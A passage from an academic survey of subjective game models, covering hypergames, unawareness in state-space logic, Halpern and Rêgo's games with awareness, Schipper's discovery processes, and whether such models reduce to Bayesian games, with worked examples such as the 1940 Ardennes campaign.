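Nearly half of the studies in Trencsenyi and colleagues' survey are theoretical. Of the 15 they class as practical, nine use a simplified hypergame. Some of these give agents subjective games but leave out the nested levels, and others use only the formula for hypergame expected utility. Trencsenyi and colleagues suggest that applications need such simplification. Their survey classifies methods but does not compare results, so it cannot show whether the full structure would have worked better.

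### Explaining an outcome after the fact

Trencsenyi's procedure starts with the objective game and an observed outcome, then searches for subjective games that would make the outcome rational. A program generates candidate games and keeps those that satisfy the strong or weak equilibrium condition and any restrictions the modeller has imposed.

The first test was mutual cooperation in the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both defect. Trencsenyi let the players rank the outcomes in one of four ways, each corresponding to a social attitude:

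| Attitude | Own payoffs, from most to least preferred | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 5, 3, 1, 0 | defect | defect |
| Altruistic | 0, 3, 1, 5 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Hostile | 5, 1, 3, 0 | defect | defect |
| Cooperative | 3, 5, 1, 0 | cooperate | defect |

A subjective game combines a player's own attitude with the one she attributes to the other player, so there are 16 in all. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both attitudes favour cooperating when the other player cooperates. Two attitudes meet this condition, so four subjective games have this equilibrium. Pairing one player's game with the other's gives 16 second-level hypergames in which both players see mutual cooperation as an equilibrium.

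An obvious objection is that, without restrictions, some subjective game will fit almost any outcome. A modeller can give every player a game in which the action they took has the highest payoff whatever the others do, which makes the observed outcome a strong equilibrium. For example, if both players chose rock in rock-paper-scissors, the modeller can suppose that each thought rock beats everything.

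The problem remains even when the players are restricted to four attitudes. By the same count, mutual defection is an equilibrium in nine of the 16 subjective games, and each outcome with a single defector is an equilibrium in two. The program would have found an explanation whatever the players had done, so finding one for cooperation is not evidence that the players had those attitudes.

Tighter restrictions can give the theory some predictive content. In Trencsenyi's first-level version, each player assumes that the other shares her attitude. A strong equilibrium with one defector would then need a single attitude that leads a player to defect against cooperation and cooperate against defection, and none of the four does. Observing a lone defector would therefore count against this version. Under the weak definition, the version does not make even this prediction, because an altruist who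 meets a selfish player will cooperate while the other defects.

In the France case, Trencsenyi fixes the preferences and the French game and uses a program to search only over the actions that Germany considers. The program finds one solution, in which Germany thinks France can only reinforce the north. But France had two options in its own game, and Germany's intelligence was about which one France would choose. If Germany's game includes both options, it has no equilibrium without randomisation. Germany would attack the north if France reinforced the Maginot Line, France would then reinforce the north, Germany would switch to the Ardennes, and France would move back to the Maginot Line. The program finds a solution only by treating a prediction of France's choice as a limit on France's options. Solving France's game first and then choosing Germany's best response explains the attack without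 this limit.

The stronger answer to the objection is to establish what each side believed from evidence other than the outcome. The low priority France gave to defending the Ardennes is such evidence, because it dates from before the attack. Bennett and his colleagues also used empirical studies to build the possible games in their 1980 analysis of violence among British football fans. They concluded that the authorities should be tolerant, because harsh preparations could lead fans to act as the authorities expected. A recommendation like this can turn out to be wrong, unlike a subjective game chosen to fit what has already happened.

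## Games with unawareness

A hypergame leaves an attack through the Ardennes out of the French game whether the French generals had dismissed it or never imagined it, but these are different states of mind. A general who gives the attack probability zero has thought about it and believes with probability one that it won't happen, whereas a general who is unaware of it has no belief about whether it will happen.

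*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the city will forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. Being unaware of something in this sense means that its possibility has not occurred to you, which is different from failing to understand it. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

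### Why a single state space is not enough

Economists usually describe knowledge with a *state space*, a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An *event* is a set of states. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it includes all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows event E, and ¬K(E) is the set of states in which she does not.

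Dekel and colleagues apply this model to Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. In state a, a man has broken in and the dog barks. In state b, a dog has broken in and the cat howls. In state c, nobody has broken in and both animals are silent. Holmes infers from the silence that the state is c. Watson misses its significance and still considers all three states possible.

Watson knows that a man has broken in when the state is a, but not when it is b or c. In b, he knows that he doesn't know this, because he knows that the state is b. In c, he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because for all he knows the state is a. So in c he seems to be unaware of a human intruder, since many economists had suggested modelling unawareness as neither knowing something nor knowing that you don't know it. But Watson never knows that the state is c, and he always knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of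 c. Since c is the only state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, the model implies that he is aware of this unawareness.

To rule out such results, Dekel and colleagues write U(E) for the set of states in which a person is unaware of E, and impose three conditions:

1. *Plausibility*: a person who is unaware of E neither knows E nor knows that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
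2. *KU introspection*: nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event, so K(U(E)) = ∅.
3. *AU introspection*: a person who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

Suppose a person is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of the event U(E). By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U(E), so the event that she doesn't know it is the whole of Ω. She therefore doesn't know Ω, although Ω is true in every state.

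The usual models assume *necessitation*, meaning that everyone always knows Ω, so nobody in them is ever unaware of anything. They also assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a person who knows an event also knows every event it implies. Because every event implies Ω, monotonicity alone is enough to ensure that a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

A modeller could drop both assumptions. Dekel and colleagues construct a Watson who, in state c, knows that no dog has broken in but doesn't know Ω. They rule him out with a milder requirement, *weak necessitation*: a person who is aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as that the statement implies itself. In a standard state space, all such truths correspond to the same event, Ω, so a person who doesn't know Ω must be unaware of every event. Anyone unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything.

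Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that a person who is unaware of something already violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model. This is a fair reply to the argument from necessitation, but it does not answer the argument from weak necessitation. Anyone who keeps the three conditions and a single standard state space must still deny that people know the obvious truths about the things they are aware of.

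### Two ways round the result

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every statement is either true or false in every state, and that whether a person knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. Under these assumptions, "it will rain or it won't" and "the city will forbid the driveway or it won't" correspond to the same event, Ω, so nobody can know one without knowing the other.

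Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had avoided the second assumption in 1988 by adding an *awareness operator*. In each state, the modeller lists the sentences that each person is aware of. A person explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible and is also on her list. The man with the driveway has sentences about rain on his list but none about regulations, so he knows that it will rain or it won't, but has no such knowledge about the city's regulations. If the list contains every sentence built from certain basic statements and no others, the three conditions hold. For example, "I am unaware of the regulations" mentions the regulations, so it is off his list too. Without such a rule, the modeller may put any sentences on the list, which makes the method flexible but means that the modeller must supply most of the assumptions about awareness.

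Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, drop the assumption that every statement is true or false in every state. They replace the single state space with a *lattice* of spaces, ordered by how much each can express. For the driveway, there are four:

- a space with four states, which settle both the rain and the regulations
- a space with two states, which settle only the rain
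- a space with two states, which settle only the regulations
- a space with one state, which settles neither

Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, found by deleting whatever the poorer space cannot express. Suppose it will rain and the city will forbid the driveway. The man considers only states in the space about rain, where the claim that the city will forbid the driveway is neither true nor false. His builder may consider states in the full space and can reason about the man's narrower view, but the man cannot suspect that the builder knows about the regulations.

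Halpern and Rêgo report that these lattices, like the other models of unawareness then available, are special cases of the awareness operator in a precise sense. Choosing between the two is therefore partly a matter of convenience. The operator applies to sentences, which logicians are used to, while lattices use the states and events familiar to economists.

### Games with awareness

Halpern and Rêgo define an *augmented game* as a game tree that also records, at each node, which sequences of moves the player about to move is aware of. It may contain extra chance moves that affect only what players are aware of. A *game with awareness* consists of a collection of augmented games and a map. One of the games, the *modeller's game*, describes what can really happen. For each node in each game, the map gives the game that the player about to move believes is the true one and the information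 set that player believes they are in.

In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, A can move down, which gives each player 1, or let B choose between down (2 for A, 3 for B) and across (0 for A, 2 for B). In the version they work out in full, both players are aware of every move, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is unaware of the option to move down.

This takes three games. The modeller's game is the tree just described. A's game begins with a chance move that makes B unaware with probability *p*, and A doesn't see the result. In the restricted game, B can only move across. The map is as follows:

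| Game | Player to move | Game that this player believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller's game | A | A's game |
| Modeller's game | B | Modeller's game |
| A's game | A | A's game |
| A's game, if B is aware | B | Modeller's game |
| A's game, if B is unaware | B | Restricted game |
| Restricted game | A or B | Restricted game |

Suppose an aware B would move down, getting 3 rather than 2. In A's game, moving across is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to her and moving down 1, so she should move across if *p* is less than one half. If *p* is 0.6, she moves down and gets 1, although moving across would have given her 2. Both players are fully aware, so A's mistaken suspicion of unawareness is enough to leave them both worse off.

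The map must satisfy several conditions. The game a player believes in contains exactly the moves the player is aware of. Players never forget a move they were aware of, and they cannot believe that someone else is aware of a move they are themselves unaware of.

Information sets also need a new interpretation. Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma, and Bob is unaware that anyone can defect. In the modeller's game, Bob's information set after Alice's hidden move still includes the history in which she defected, though he can't consider that history possible. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define an information set as the histories in which a player has received the same signals, even if the player is unaware of some of them.

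### Generalized Nash equilibrium

An ordinary strategy is a complete plan, and a player cannot plan for moves she is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo instead give each player a separate *local strategy* for each game the player might believe is the true one. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, each local strategy is a best response to the other local strategies within the game the player believes in. The example has four local strategies. A has one for A's game and one for the restricted game, and B has one for the modeller's game and one for the restricted game.

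To prove that every game with awareness has such an equilibrium, they glue the games into one ordinary tree:

1. Chance draws one game from the collection. Any probabilities will do, as long as every game has a positive one.
2. Play follows the tree of that game, without any branch that begins with a move the mover is unaware of.
3. Each pair of a player and a game that the player believes in becomes a separate player.
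4. Each of these players collects the usual payoff if chance has drawn the game that he or she believes in, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose chance draws each of the three games with probability 1/3. The A who believes in A's game moves there and also in the modeller's game, but she receives a payoff only in A's game, because she doesn't believe in the modeller's. Moving across therefore gives her an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*)/3 and moving down gives her 1/3, the same comparison as before. The Nash equilibria of the glued game match the generalized equilibria of the original one. Games with infinitely many players don't always have an equilibrium, but the glued game has one even if the collection of games is infinite, because each player has finitely many information sets, remembers everything, and has a payoff that depends on finitely many other players.

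The proof still works if players have false beliefs about the payoffs, about who moves or sees what, or about the entire game. The definition therefore covers mistaken players as well as unaware ones, but it can rule out very little. In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) prove, in essence, that a strategy in an ordinary one-shot game is *rationalizable* exactly when it is part of a generalized Nash equilibrium of some game with awareness built on that game. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about opponents who are themselves playing best responses to some belief, and so on.

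For example, in the game where Ann and Bob each yield or push, both may push, as in a weak hypergame equilibrium. This can be modelled with three identical copies of the game. In the modeller's copy, Ann believes she is playing the second copy, where she pushes and Bob yields, while Bob believes he is playing the third, where he pushes and Ann yields. Each plays a best response in the copy they believe they are playing, so both push and get nothing. A firm prediction again requires independent evidence about which games the players believe they are playing.

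A generalized equilibrium can also depend on an empty threat. In A and B's game, an aware B may plan to move across. A then moves down whatever *p* is, and B's plan doesn't lower his payoff because he never has to carry it out. In ordinary games, one defence of such equilibria is to imagine that each player writes a computer program to play the game and then leaves, so the threat is binding. Rêgo and Halpern point out that this defence fails when awareness can change, because a player who discovers new moves has to write a new program. They therefore generalize *sequential equilibrium*, which requires a best response at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Under this requirement, an aware B must plan to move down.

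### Suspecting that something is missing

People often suspect that they have overlooked something. Dekel and colleagues accept that a player may know that there is something he is unaware of, as long as he doesn't know what it is. In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) show that under the standard logic of belief and awareness, a player cannot even believe that there is something he is unaware of. They argue that a player with limited reasoning powers may still find inductive support for this belief. For example, someone who has often been surprised by the small print in contracts has some reason to expect another surprise.

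Halpern and Rêgo represent the suspicion with a *virtual move*. The player adds an unnamed move to her game and guesses what would follow. Suppose A is unaware that B can move down but suspects that he has some other option. If she thinks he will use it with probability 0.6 and guesses that it would give her 2, her expected payoff from moving across is 1.2, and she risks it. Chess programs do something similar when they search a few moves ahead and then estimate the value of the resulting position. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that this describes human chess players better than the complete game tree does, since players know the rules but are not aware of all their consequences.

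### Feinberg's approach and rationalizability

Yossi Feinberg developed his theory of unawareness at about the same time. He describes each player by the moves and players that the player is aware of, those that the player thinks each other player is aware of, and so on through every layer. Halpern and Rêgo object that, in his games with several moves, what a player is aware of determines which game the player believes in, so two players who are aware of the same moves cannot disagree about what a third believes. Feinberg also has to specify a default action for any player whom someone is unaware of, and Halpern and Rêgo see no general way to choose one.

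Feinberg (2004), in *Subjective Reasoning*, shows that a little doubt about unawareness can lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Normally both players defect throughout, because they will defect in the last round whatever has happened, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

A simplified calculation shows what the doubt changes. Ann and Bob play 51 rounds with the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. Bob may be unaware of defection until he sees it. Against an unaware Bob, Ann can cooperate for 50 rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 155. If she defects at once, she gets 5 and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 55. Against a Bob who always defects, cooperating in the first round costs her only 1. She should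 therefore start by cooperating if the probability that Bob is unaware is more than 1/101. (The calculation fixes what an aware Bob does, whereas Feinberg's players all choose rationally.)

In later work on games with a single round of simultaneous moves, Feinberg defines an *extended Nash equilibrium* and proves that one always exists. He also translates these games into Bayesian games and finds that the Bayesian equilibria include outcomes that the extended Nash equilibrium excludes. The wider set of outcomes corresponds to a version of rationalizability.

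Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, apply rationalizability to games represented as forests of trees, in which each poorer tree is the full tree with some moves missing. A player's information set may be in a poorer tree than the node that play has reached. The modeller eliminates strategies in rounds. The first round removes any strategy that is not rational under some belief at each information set. In later rounds, players must explain what they see, wherever possible, by strategies of the others that have survived so far. A player who sees a surprising move therefore tries to explain it as rational before concluding that it was a mistake.

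Unlike an equilibrium, this procedure doesn't require players to predict each other correctly, so it suits situations they haven't faced before. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) applies the forest to designing mechanisms, which are rules that turn participants' reports into a joint decision. Chance draws each participant's preferences and level of awareness, and the draw in a rich tree determines the corresponding draw in each poorer one.

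### When play reveals the unforeseen

When the visitor who has never heard of the well meets an opponent who throws it, their strategies are a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the opponent's advantage lasts only one round because she has then seen the well. She is now in a different game, and in its only equilibrium both players throw paper, scissors and the well equally often. Neither player throws rock, because the well does no worse than rock against every throw.

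Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, calls a game with unawareness "self-destroying" if playing it can change a player's view of the game. He distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds ones she had not conceived of. In his main example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and delegating is her better choice in both cases. She is unaware of a third action, which is best for him and leaves her with 0. She delegates, he takes the third action and gets 10, and the next time she does the job herself.

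All the solution concepts for games with unawareness that Schipper cites give the same prediction for the first time the game is played, but he objects to calling this predicted play an equilibrium. Players are usually expected to predict each other correctly because they have played before and their behaviour has settled down, but in this game a single round of experience changes what the manager does. A generalized Nash equilibrium still describes what is rational for each player in the game they believe in. However, it does not explain why players meeting for the first time should predict each other correctly, a problem that rationalizability avoids.

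Schipper models repeated play as a *discovery process*. After each play, every player's information sets move into the richest tree that the player has become aware of, and the next play starts with these information sets. Players never lose awareness, and a finite tree allows only finitely many games with unawareness. The process therefore cannot cycle and must reach a game that further play doesn't change, which Schipper calls a *self-confirming game*.

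Players may still be unaware of something at that point. In a second example, the manager also has a hidden action, which becomes available only if the agent first takes one of his ordinary actions. The agent's own hidden action looks better to him whatever she does, so he never takes the ordinary one and never discovers hers. This outcome is worse for both of them than the one her hidden action would bring. She would like to tell him about it, but she has no way to do so in the game. If the agent had once taken the ordinary action by mistake and the manager had then used her hidden action, they would have settled on the better outcome, and she would never have discovered his hidden action. What players remain unaware of can therefore depend on an early mistake.

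Schipper proves that rationalizable play always leads to a self-confirming game, and that this game has a stable pattern of behaviour that doesn't contradict anyone's beliefs. His proof needs to allow random behaviour. In ordinary games where nobody forgets anything, choosing a complete plan at random before play is equivalent to randomising at each information set (Kuhn's theorem). A player cannot choose at random among plans that include moves she has never heard of, so Schipper treats such random plans only as a device for the modeller. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) is about the equivalence in games with unawareness.

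Two of Schipper's assumptions limit what his result covers. First, he assumes that players care only about the current play. This rules out hiding an action to use later, as Ann does when she saves her defection for the last round. A patient agent might hold back his hidden action to keep the manager delegating. Second, he assumes that players know their own payoff by the end of each play, even when it comes from something they have just discovered. He admits that this is not always realistic, since Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without realising that they were harmful.

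### Making others aware

Players can also deliberately reveal something that others are unaware of. In Schipper's example, two players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes play a game twice. Player 1 can also opt out, and player 2 is unaware of this. If player 1 opts out the first time, player 2 discovers the option. If player 1 then plays the second time, player 2 can infer that player 1 expects to get more from playing than from opting out, and is therefore aiming for the outcome she prefers.

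A person who learns of a new chance event also needs to give it a probability. Halpern and Rêgo describe models by Ozbay and by Filiz in which a fully aware player decides what to disclose, such as an insurer choosing which risks to mention in a contract. Suppose that, in a given year, a house will burn down with probability 0.1, flood with probability 0.2, and otherwise be safe. In Feinberg's approach, a customer who is unaware of floods has the true relative odds of the other outcomes, so she gives fire a probability of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Halpern and Rêgo don't require this, because they see no reason why someone who has just become aware of an event should know how likely it is. Ozbay makes the customer's new belief part of the equilibrium.

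*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a *principal*, such as an insurer or employer, who deals with an agent whose type she doesn't know. Its solution concept is a version of rationalizability that uses an open set of beliefs about the agent's type, with the same types possible under every belief. The principal's choice therefore doesn't have to rest on one exact probability for a type she has only just heard of.

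## Do subjective game models reduce to Bayesian games?

Hypergames, networks of influence diagrams and games with awareness all keep a separate game for each player's view. An economist might call this unnecessary, because a single Bayesian game can hold all the views at once. The argument has four steps:

1. A modeller can express any disagreement about which actions or players exist as a disagreement about payoffs.
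2. A player's payoffs and beliefs, including beliefs about other players' beliefs, make up a type.
3. A type's best response depends only on that type's own beliefs, so Bayesian equilibrium doesn't need a common prior.
4. Every collection of subjective games is therefore a Bayesian game, though perhaps one without a common prior.

The types in step 2 have to include a player's beliefs as well as their private information. Battigalli calls a Bayesian game "simple" if a type consists only of private information, which then determines the player's beliefs. That is not enough here, because the trusting child and the wary child want the same thing from the same father and differ only in what they think of him.

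The conclusion in step 4 can mean that the two kinds of model predict the same choices, that they describe the same states of mind, or that they take the same amount of space and work. The argument best supports the first reading, but even then it needs some conditions.

### Turning missing actions into bad payoffs

Harsanyi argued for step 1 on the grounds that a player will never use a strategy that is unavailable to him or always disastrous for him. He therefore included in each player's strategy set everything that anyone in the game thinks the player might be able to do, and assumed that everyone knows the whole set. Someone who gave probability 0.2 to a strategy being unavailable now gives probability 0.2 to its being disastrous.

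Uncertainty about who sees what fits the same scheme. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can see his opponent's hand in a mirror has strategies that other players lack, such as "throw whatever beats the hand in the mirror". Uncertainty about whether he has a mirror is therefore uncertainty about whether he has those strategies. The same uncertainty can be coded in more than one way. Harsanyi's example is an army that doesn't know how many guns the enemy has. If a strategy means firing a given number of guns, the army is unsure which strategies the enemy has. If it means firing a given percentage of them, the army is unsure what each strategy would achieve.

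Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, turn this idea into a procedure for hypergames. They extend every subjective game so that all have the same players and actions. A player whom someone overlooked gets an extra action, "non-participation", and in the game of whoever overlooked him, every other action is disastrous for him. Each game's original outcomes keep their payoffs. In the new outcomes, anyone who takes an action that the game originally lacked gets −∞, and everyone else gets a fixed number *c*.

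The French game of 1940 had two German attacks and two French defences. After the extension, with Germany's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | *c*, −∞ |
| **Germany attacks the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | *c*, −∞ |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | −∞, *c* | −∞, *c* | −∞, −∞ |

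The only equilibrium is still for Germany to attack the north and France to reinforce it. Sasaki and Kijima prove that, for strategies without randomisation, the extension never adds or removes a Nash equilibrium of a subjective game. With randomisation, a modeller would replace −∞ with a very large finite loss, because an infinite loss with probability zero has no defined expected value.

Three types are enough to reproduce the campaign. France is sure it faces a Germany that sees the French game. This imagined Germany and the real Germany are both sure they face France as it really is, but only the real Germany sees the whole objective game. In the only Bayesian equilibrium, the imagined Germany attacks the north, France reinforces the north, and the real Germany attacks through the Ardennes. A Bayesian game can therefore contain a strategic surprise, although the objective game has no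 equilibrium with this attack.

This version includes the fact that Germany knew how France saw the situation, so it requires a hypergame with levels. Sasaki and Kijima (2016) extend their comparison to such hypergames in *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*.

### Which equilibria carry over

The 2012 paper deals with the simplest hypergames, in which each player thinks that everyone shares her view. In its opening example, Row believes that he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and Column believes that she is in a game like the one in which Ann and Bob each yield or push. The two games differ only in which outcome is worst for a player. Row thinks it is yielding alone, and Column thinks it is both players pushing. Row's payoff comes first:

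| Outcome | Payoffs in Row's game | Payoffs in Column's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Column pushes | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Only Row pushes | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Both push | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Bayesian version has four types, one for each player and game, and every type is sure that the other player believes in the same game. The actual players are the Row who believes in the prisoner's dilemma and the Column who believes in the other game.

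Sasaki and Kijima say that such beliefs are never consistent with a common prior. This needs a qualification, because a lottery that gave both players the first game half the time and the second game the other half would produce the beliefs of all four types, though never the actual pair of types.

Sasaki and Kijima first prove that an outcome is a weak equilibrium of the hypergame, which they call a hyper Nash equilibrium, exactly when the actual types choose it in some Bayesian equilibrium. In the example, both types who believe in the prisoner's dilemma push. The other two types play an equilibrium of their own game, in which one of them pushes, and it can be either one. The actual Row therefore pushes, while the actual Column either pushes or yields. These two outcomes are the weak equilibria of the hypergame.

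Their second result concerns a *best response equilibrium*, in which each player's action is a best response, in her own game, to what the others actually do. In the only such equilibrium here, Row pushes and Column yields, because in her game that gets her 2 rather than 1. Row can't explain her choice, because in his game she would get 2 by pushing and only 1 by yielding. Sasaki and Kijima show that every best response equilibrium corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game whose lottery always selects the actual types. Since the lottery never selects the other types, the equilibrium doesn't restrict their actions.

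The converse can fail, because extending the games may create new equilibria. Suppose the visitor who has never heard of the well throws rock and her opponent throws the well. In her extended game, she gets *c* against the well whatever she throws, so rock is a best response. Her opponent can't do better than win, so the outcome is a best response equilibrium of the extended games, even though paper would have beaten the well. It is not an equilibrium of the original hypergame, where her game doesn't include the well. Sasaki and Kijima prove that no new equilibria appear if everyone knows who is playing and knows every action that each player thinks he has.

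They also claim that the strong hypergame equilibrium, an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium of every subjective game, has no counterpart among the existing concepts for Bayesian games. It has no standard name there, but if everybody agrees on who is playing, it is a Bayesian equilibrium in which all types of each player take the same action.

### Size and effort

The Bayesian version can look enormous compared with the hypergame. Suppose ten players have two actions each, and each player has a different subjective game. Each of the ten games has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes and ten payoffs per outcome, so the hypergame contains 102,400 numbers. The Bayesian game has ten types per player and therefore 10¹⁰ combinations of types. A full table would list about ten trillion payoffs for each player.

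Almost all of these entries would be repetitions, because in this construction a type's payoff doesn't depend on the other players' types. Without the repetitions, the table has 10 × 1,024 entries per player, or 102,400 in total, the same as the hypergame. The exponential growth that Gal and Pfeffer report for converting their networks into Bayesian games also depends on writing out the Bayesian game in full.

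Sasaki and Kijima recommend hypergames partly because the analyst doesn't have to specify an action for every type. This saves work for best response equilibria, which depend only on each player's own payoffs in her own game. It saves less for weak equilibria. To check whether Row's action belongs to an equilibrium of his game, the analyst must also work out what Column does in that equilibrium, which is the action of the Column type who shares Row's view, so the analyst does the same calculations but reports fewer of the results.

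### Moving beliefs into payoffs

Steps 1 to 3 produce a Bayesian game that may still lack a common prior. If the game has finitely many types, the conversion in Myerson's 1991 textbook, which moved the child's beliefs about the father into the child's payoffs, turns it into one with a common prior.

Let |T_−i| be the number of combinations of types that the players other than *i* can have. The modeller gives all combinations of types equal probability and replaces player *i*'s payoff u_i with

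|T_−i| × p_i(t_−i | t_i) × u_i

Each type now gives every combination of the others' types probability 1/|T_−i|. Its expected payoff is

Σ (1/|T_−i|) × |T_−i| × p_i(t_−i | t_i) × u_i = Σ p_i(t_−i | t_i) × u_i

where both sums run over the others' types. The right-hand side is the expected payoff in the original game. Since this holds for every action and for any strategies of the other players, every type has the same best responses as before, and the two games have the same Bayesian equilibria. The equal probabilities are only a convenience. Any common prior that gives every combination a positive probability will do if the modeller adjusts the payoffs to match.

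Ann and Bob's bet on a coin, in which Ann gives heads probability 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4, shows what the conversion does to a disagreement. The coin can be a third player with two types and nothing to decide, so |T_−i| is 2 for both Ann and Bob. If the coin lands heads, Ann's payoff is 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.4 and Bob's is 2 × 0.4 × (−1) = −0.8. The full set of payoffs is:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff at even odds |
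|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann, who backs heads** | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Bob, who backs tails** | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ann and Bob now agree that the coin is fair, and each expects to gain exactly as much as before. But the original bet only moved money between them, whereas the payoffs in the new one total 0.6 however the coin lands. A regulator who mistook the new payoffs for money would conclude that banning the bet destroys something of value.

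The theorems about common priors still hold in the converted game, but they no longer apply to this bet. They rule out common knowledge that both players expect to gain from a bet whose payoffs always sum to zero, and here the payoffs sum to 0.6. The conversion therefore can't show that the common prior assumption is harmless. It produces a common prior for any beliefs, but the conclusions that economists wanted to draw from a common prior no longer follow.

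The two versions also differ in how Ann responds to new information. Suppose someone convinces her that the coin is fair. The original Ann no longer expects to gain from the bet. The converted Ann already thought the coin was fair, so she still wants to bet. The conversion is reliable only for the game as written, but a modeller can avoid this problem by including the possible news in the states before converting the payoffs.

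The result is even stranger for Row and Column. Each type gives probability 1 to an opponent who shares its view, so the conversion doubles its payoffs against that opponent and sets its payoffs against the other type to zero. Because the actual Row and Column have different views, neither cares in the converted game how their actual encounter turns out. Their choices are still the right ones, because each chooses according to its payoffs against the type it expects to face.

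The conversion is possible because a person's choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by payoffs. Economists usually separate the two by assuming that a prize is worth the same to a person in every state, and the conversion drops that assumption. This doesn't affect predictions of what Ann does, but it matters for anyone who wants to know what she believes, or whether telling her the truth would change her mind.

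### Players who choose badly and players who discover

Harsanyi's case for step 1 assumes that nobody takes a disastrous action. In *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, Stuart and Hu (2002) argue that the method appears to rely on the players being rational, and perhaps on common belief that they are. They show that without this common belief, the original and transformed games can have different implications.

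Suppose, for example, that a rock-paper-scissors player has hurt her hand and can't throw scissors, and that she picks uniformly at random among the throws she can make. She throws rock and paper half the time each, so her opponent should throw paper, which earns 1/2 on average. Now suppose the modeller instead lets her throw scissors but gives her a terrible payoff for it. Because she ignores payoffs, she throws each of the three a third of the time, and paper earns her opponent 0 on average.

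Stuart and Hu repair the method with the belief systems that Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995. A type in such a system specifies what the player does as well as what she wants and believes. The modeller can then state directly that no type, rational or irrational, throws scissors.

Unawareness causes a different problem. In the extended game, the visitor has known about the well all along and believes that throwing it would be a disaster for her opponent. When he throws it, she must conclude that he has made a terrible mistake. If she still thinks he is sensible, she expects him not to repeat it and goes back to throwing rock, paper and scissors equally often. A visitor who had been unaware of the well would start throwing it herself. Sasaki and Kijima make the general point that a player who meets an action she had never thought of may revise her game in a way that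 the extended game doesn't allow.

A defender of the reduction can add another type of opponent, for whom the well is a good throw, and suppose that the visitor gives this type a probability of one in a million. This hardly changes her first throw, and after she sees the well, Bayes' rule makes her almost certain that she is facing this type. This answers the objection as far as her throws are concerned.

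A one-in-a-million belief in the well still doesn't describe a person who has never heard of it. A visitor with that belief would accept a bet that her opponent will throw the well if the odds were long enough, and she might ask about the house rules if she lost nothing by asking. The visitor in the original story would have no such reason to do either. Giving her even the smallest doubt also gives her the concept of the well, and the impossibility result for standard state spaces shows that no choice of probabilities can avoid this while she keeps the ordinary logic of belief.

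Sasaki and Kijima point out that hypergames, like Bayesian games, don't distinguish an action the agent has considered and dismissed from one it has never imagined. Games with awareness do make this distinction, so they are the strongest case against the claim that Bayesian games can describe every state of mind.

### How the players know one another's strategies

Step 3 is correct about best responses, but equilibrium also requires every type to be right about what each type of the other players would do. The players can sometimes work this out. For example, France could predict the imagined Germany's attack because attacking the north was better for that Germany whatever France did.

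The family game, by contrast, has three similar equilibria, one for each of the child's throws (rock, paper or scissors). The child can't work out from the payoffs which of these the fathers have in mind.

The child could learn from experience what each type of father throws. Suppose she plays many fathers, three quarters of whom are indulgent, but starts out believing that nine in ten are. She learns that indulgent fathers throw scissors and competitive fathers throw paper. But if she has seen enough throws to be sure of this, she has also seen scissors about three times in four, so the experience that would justify the equilibrium should also have corrected her odds.

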